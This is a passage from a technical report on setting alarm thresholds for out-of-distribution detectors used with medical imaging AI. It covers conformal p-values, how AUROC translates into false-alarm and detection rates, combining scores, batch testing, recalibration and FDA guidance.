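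If a hospital's images have no usual orientation and it uses blur or added noise instead of rotations, it can't use the same blur or noise again in step 5. The test shifts should include images both smoother and noisier than the archive, since several scores fail in only one of these directions. Images from another hospital's scanner would be better still. If someone changes a setting because of the results, those shifts have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

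### Conformal p-values

Step 4 needs no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. Suppose the threshold group has $n$ images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The conformal p-value of a new input is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where the numerator counts the new input and all the ID images that score at least as high. If 11 of 500 ID images do, the p-value is 12/501, or 0.024. The detector raises the alarm when the p-value is at most the chosen false-alarm rate.

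The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is in the top 25 is 25/501, just under 5%. The detector therefore raises an alarm at the 5% setting when the input scores above the 25th-highest ID score, and at the 1% setting when it scores above the fifth-highest.

With 500 images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so a detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would never flag an input. That rate requires at least 999 images.

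*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one. At the 1% setting with 500 images, about 13% of hospitals would by chance have a true false-alarm rate above 1.5%. A stricter threshold protects against this. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a way to pick one from the ranked scores so that the error stays below the chosen level with high probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, a hospital with 500 images would use the 19th-highest score instead of the 25th. Bates and colleagues also give a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which is useful if a hospital may want to change its threshold later.

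The ranking argument requires the new input to be exchangeable with the threshold group, meaning that every order of the combined images is equally probable. Including several images of one patient breaks this condition because they resemble one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses the same problem in robots, where successive moments of a run are correlated, by calibrating the detector on whole runs. This limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, provided that nothing about the runs has changed. A screening programme could likewise set its threshold using the highest score from each examination. Otherwise, if an examination had four independent images, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%.

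A detector can satisfy this guarantee and still miss most OOD inputs. At the 5% setting, a random score satisfies it but catches only 5% of them. A score that tends to rank ID inputs as more anomalous than OOD inputs catches even fewer. For example, EigenScore's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against faces is 0.427, which corresponds to catching about 3% of the faces at the same setting if ID and OOD scores are Gaussian with equal variance.

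### From AUROC to alarms

DUO achieves an AUROC of about 0.87 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 or faces. If the ID and OOD scores are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of $A$ means that the OOD average is $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$ standard deviations above the ID average, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For $A = 0.87$, $d$ is 1.59. The threshold for 5% false alarms is 1.64 standard deviations above the ID average, which is slightly above the OOD average, so the detector catches 48% of OOD inputs. At 1% false alarms, the threshold rises to 2.33 standard deviations and the detector catches 23%.

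Now suppose that a programme scores 100,000 images a year and one in 1,000 is OOD.

| AUROC | False-alarm rate | OOD images caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 5% | 48 | 4,995 | 1.0% |
| 0.87 | 1% | 23 | 999 | 2.3% |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

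Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 produces mostly false alarms at all three settings, because ID images are so much more common than OOD images. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 then misses almost all OOD images.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed OOD image. At an AUROC of 0.87, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds 3,996 false alarms and 25 detections, or about 160 false alarms for each extra detection. This is worthwhile only if missing an OOD image is more than about 160 times as harmful as a false alarm.

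The 5% setting may be acceptable in a screening programme where a radiologist reads every image anyway, since false alarms then only mean that the radiologist reads one image in 20 without the algorithm's help. Someone cleaning a large collection of satellite images can also accept losing 5% of the good ones. But a car that checks ten images a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average at the 1% setting, which is intolerable if each one makes it brake. And a hospital that wants radiologists to stop reading images that raise no alarm can't rely on a detector that misses 52 of 100 OOD images.

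These figures depend on the Gaussian assumption as well as the AUROC. If OOD scores are twice as spread out as ID scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches 54% of OOD inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 23% when the spreads are equal. Step 5 should therefore measure the share of OOD inputs caught at the actual threshold. With 100 test images per shift, that share has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

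### When the direction of the error is unknown

All of this assumes that OOD inputs score higher than ID inputs. If the OOD average were instead 1.59 standard deviations below the ID average, the 5% setting would catch fewer than one OOD input in 1,000. A two-sided test splits the allowed false alarms equally between high and low scores, and it catches 36% of OOD inputs whether their average is above or below the ID average by that amount. When OOD inputs do score higher, the two-sided test catches a quarter fewer of them than the one-sided test.

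The likelihood score can miss smooth images and the covariance score can miss distant ones, so it makes sense to use both. But running each detector at a 5% false-alarm rate and raising an alarm when either responds can produce up to 10% false alarms. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes that conformal calibration controls false alarms for each detector but not for several combined. Running each detector at 2.5% restores the 5% limit, however strongly the scores are correlated. If both tests are also two-sided, each of the four tails gets only 1.25%, and the combined test catches an OOD shift that affects just one score 26% of the time.

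A joint test uses the relationship between the scores. Let $z$ contain the two standardised scores and $C$ their correlation matrix on ID images. The detection score is

$$s(x) = z^\top C^{-1} z ,$$

which averages 2 for ID inputs. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, and an input is 1.5 standard deviations high on one and 1.5 low on the other. Neither value is remarkable and their average is zero, so a weighted average like DUO's could miss the input. The joint score is 45, because ID inputs almost never combine the two values in this way. An input that is 1.5 high on both gets only 2.4.

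*GEPC* offers a joint fit of this kind for its own statistics at several noise levels. The hospital would estimate $C$ on the settings group and then compute conformal p-values for the joint score alone. These p-values give the right false-alarm rate even if the scores are far from Gaussian, though the test may then detect fewer out-of-distribution images. The benchmarks discussed earlier did not test likelihood and covariance scores together, so the gain from combining them on real images is unknown. If a hospital can't predict how new images will differ, I would still be wary of any one-sided score, and the joint test seems a more sensible default.

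### What follows an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to have a person look at the input. At the 5% setting in the table, the programme would get about 20 alarms per working day, of which roughly one a week would be real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may well start to dismiss them. Reviewers also need to know what to check. The Philips mammograms did not look wrong to the radiologists who read them, so a reviewer who looked only at the picture might have dismissed every alarm. It would have been more useful to check which machine made the image and how the algorithm performs on that machine.

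The system can also abstain, giving the radiologist no rating. This is safe only if someone is available to read the image unaided. Abstaining can also be unfair, because the false-alarm rate is an average over all patients and can be much higher for some groups. If 5% of patients have implants and 40% of their images raise a false alarm, the overall rate is still 5% when the rate for everyone else is about 3%. The hospital should therefore count alarms separately for each patient group and each machine.

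A robot or a car can't wait for a reviewer, so it needs a fallback controller, such as one that slows it to a stop. The fallback should not depend on the same camera and network, since an input that causes errors in the main controller could cause errors in the fallback too. Stopping has risks, and so does delay. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost four metres in the 0.28 seconds that DUO takes for a small image.

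### Single inputs and batches

A new scanner produces many unusual images, so the one-in-1,000 calculation no longer applies. With an AUROC of 0.87 and the 5% setting, 100 of its images would raise about 48 alarms, when the hospital expects five. The hospital can notice the change from that excess without deciding which individual alarms are real.

Testing images in batches can also reveal shifts that are too small to detect reliably in single images. Suppose a software update raises the scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57. Comparing the average score of 100 new images with that of 500 calibration images would detect this shift 74% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The hospital should group images by machine, because including images from unchanged machines dilutes the shift. It should also keep the alarm for single images, because a batch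 test comes too late for the first patients.

Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values into a batch test, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all rely on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new image looks a little too unusual. Bates and colleagues show that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. For 100 images and a calibration set of 500, their formula gives 6.7%. Adjusting the critical value corrects the error. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A daily test produces one about every 20 days at a 5% rate and about every three years at 0.1%.

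To pick out individual images from a large batch, the hospital can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged images that are really ID. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values and flags the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$ and $q$ is the permitted share. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps to this limit on average even though the p-values share a calibration set, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the resulting dependence between p-values allows this. However, the calibration set has to be large. In a batch of 1,000 images, with a permitted share of 10% and a smallest possible p-value of 1/501, the procedure flags either no images or at least 20. Flagging a single OOD image would take at least 9,999 calibration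 images.

### Recalibration

ID data change over time for harmless reasons, such as a new compression setting or an older population of patients. If the ID scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 13%. If they fall by as much, the rate drops to 1.6%. The drop is easier to overlook because nobody complains about missing alarms, so a hospital should watch for both rises and falls in the alarm rate.

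Automatically resetting the threshold on recent images is dangerous. Suppose a third of them come from a new machine, and 48% of that machine's images raise an alarm. A new threshold that brings the overall alarm rate back to 5% would cut the new machine's rate to 14%, even if the diagnostic algorithm still misses cancers on its images. The hospital should first check the algorithm's results on the new machine's images. If they are good, it can add such images to the calibration set or set a separate threshold for the machine. Keeping an unchanged copy of the original calibration set for comparison guards against slow drift that looks harmless at each update.

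If only the score distribution has shifted, new images for the threshold group are enough. Any change to the diffusion model, the image preprocessing or the noise levels produces a different score, so the procedure has to start again from step 2.

### Guidance for medical devices

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft recommends that manufacturers tell users how to ensure that input data are compatible with the device and appropriate for it. If safe use depends on users monitoring the device's performance, the draft also recommends that manufacturers describe the monitoring tools and how to use them. An OOD detector could be used both to check inputs and to monitor performance.

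The FDA's recommendations for testing resemble step 5. The agency advises manufacturers to assess, as far as the risk warrants, how well a device performs when its input changes in reasonably foreseeable ways. The test data should be independent of the training data, for instance from entirely different clinical sites, and inaccessible to the developers. The FDA also recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, broken down by clinical site and by the equipment that recorded the data. A breakdown by machine revealed the gap in the Swiss mammography programme.

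According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre said the draft also covers monitoring after release, because models may become less accurate over time. The agency then asked for public comments by December 1, 2025 on practical ways to measure performance in use (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

Recalibration may fall under separate guidance that the FDA finalised in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan exactly. A rule for resetting the threshold seems well suited to such a plan, since the manufacturer can specify beforehand which images qualify, how many it needs and which tests the new threshold must pass.

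The FDA had still not finalized the January 2025 draft in October 2026, when it made doing so a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).
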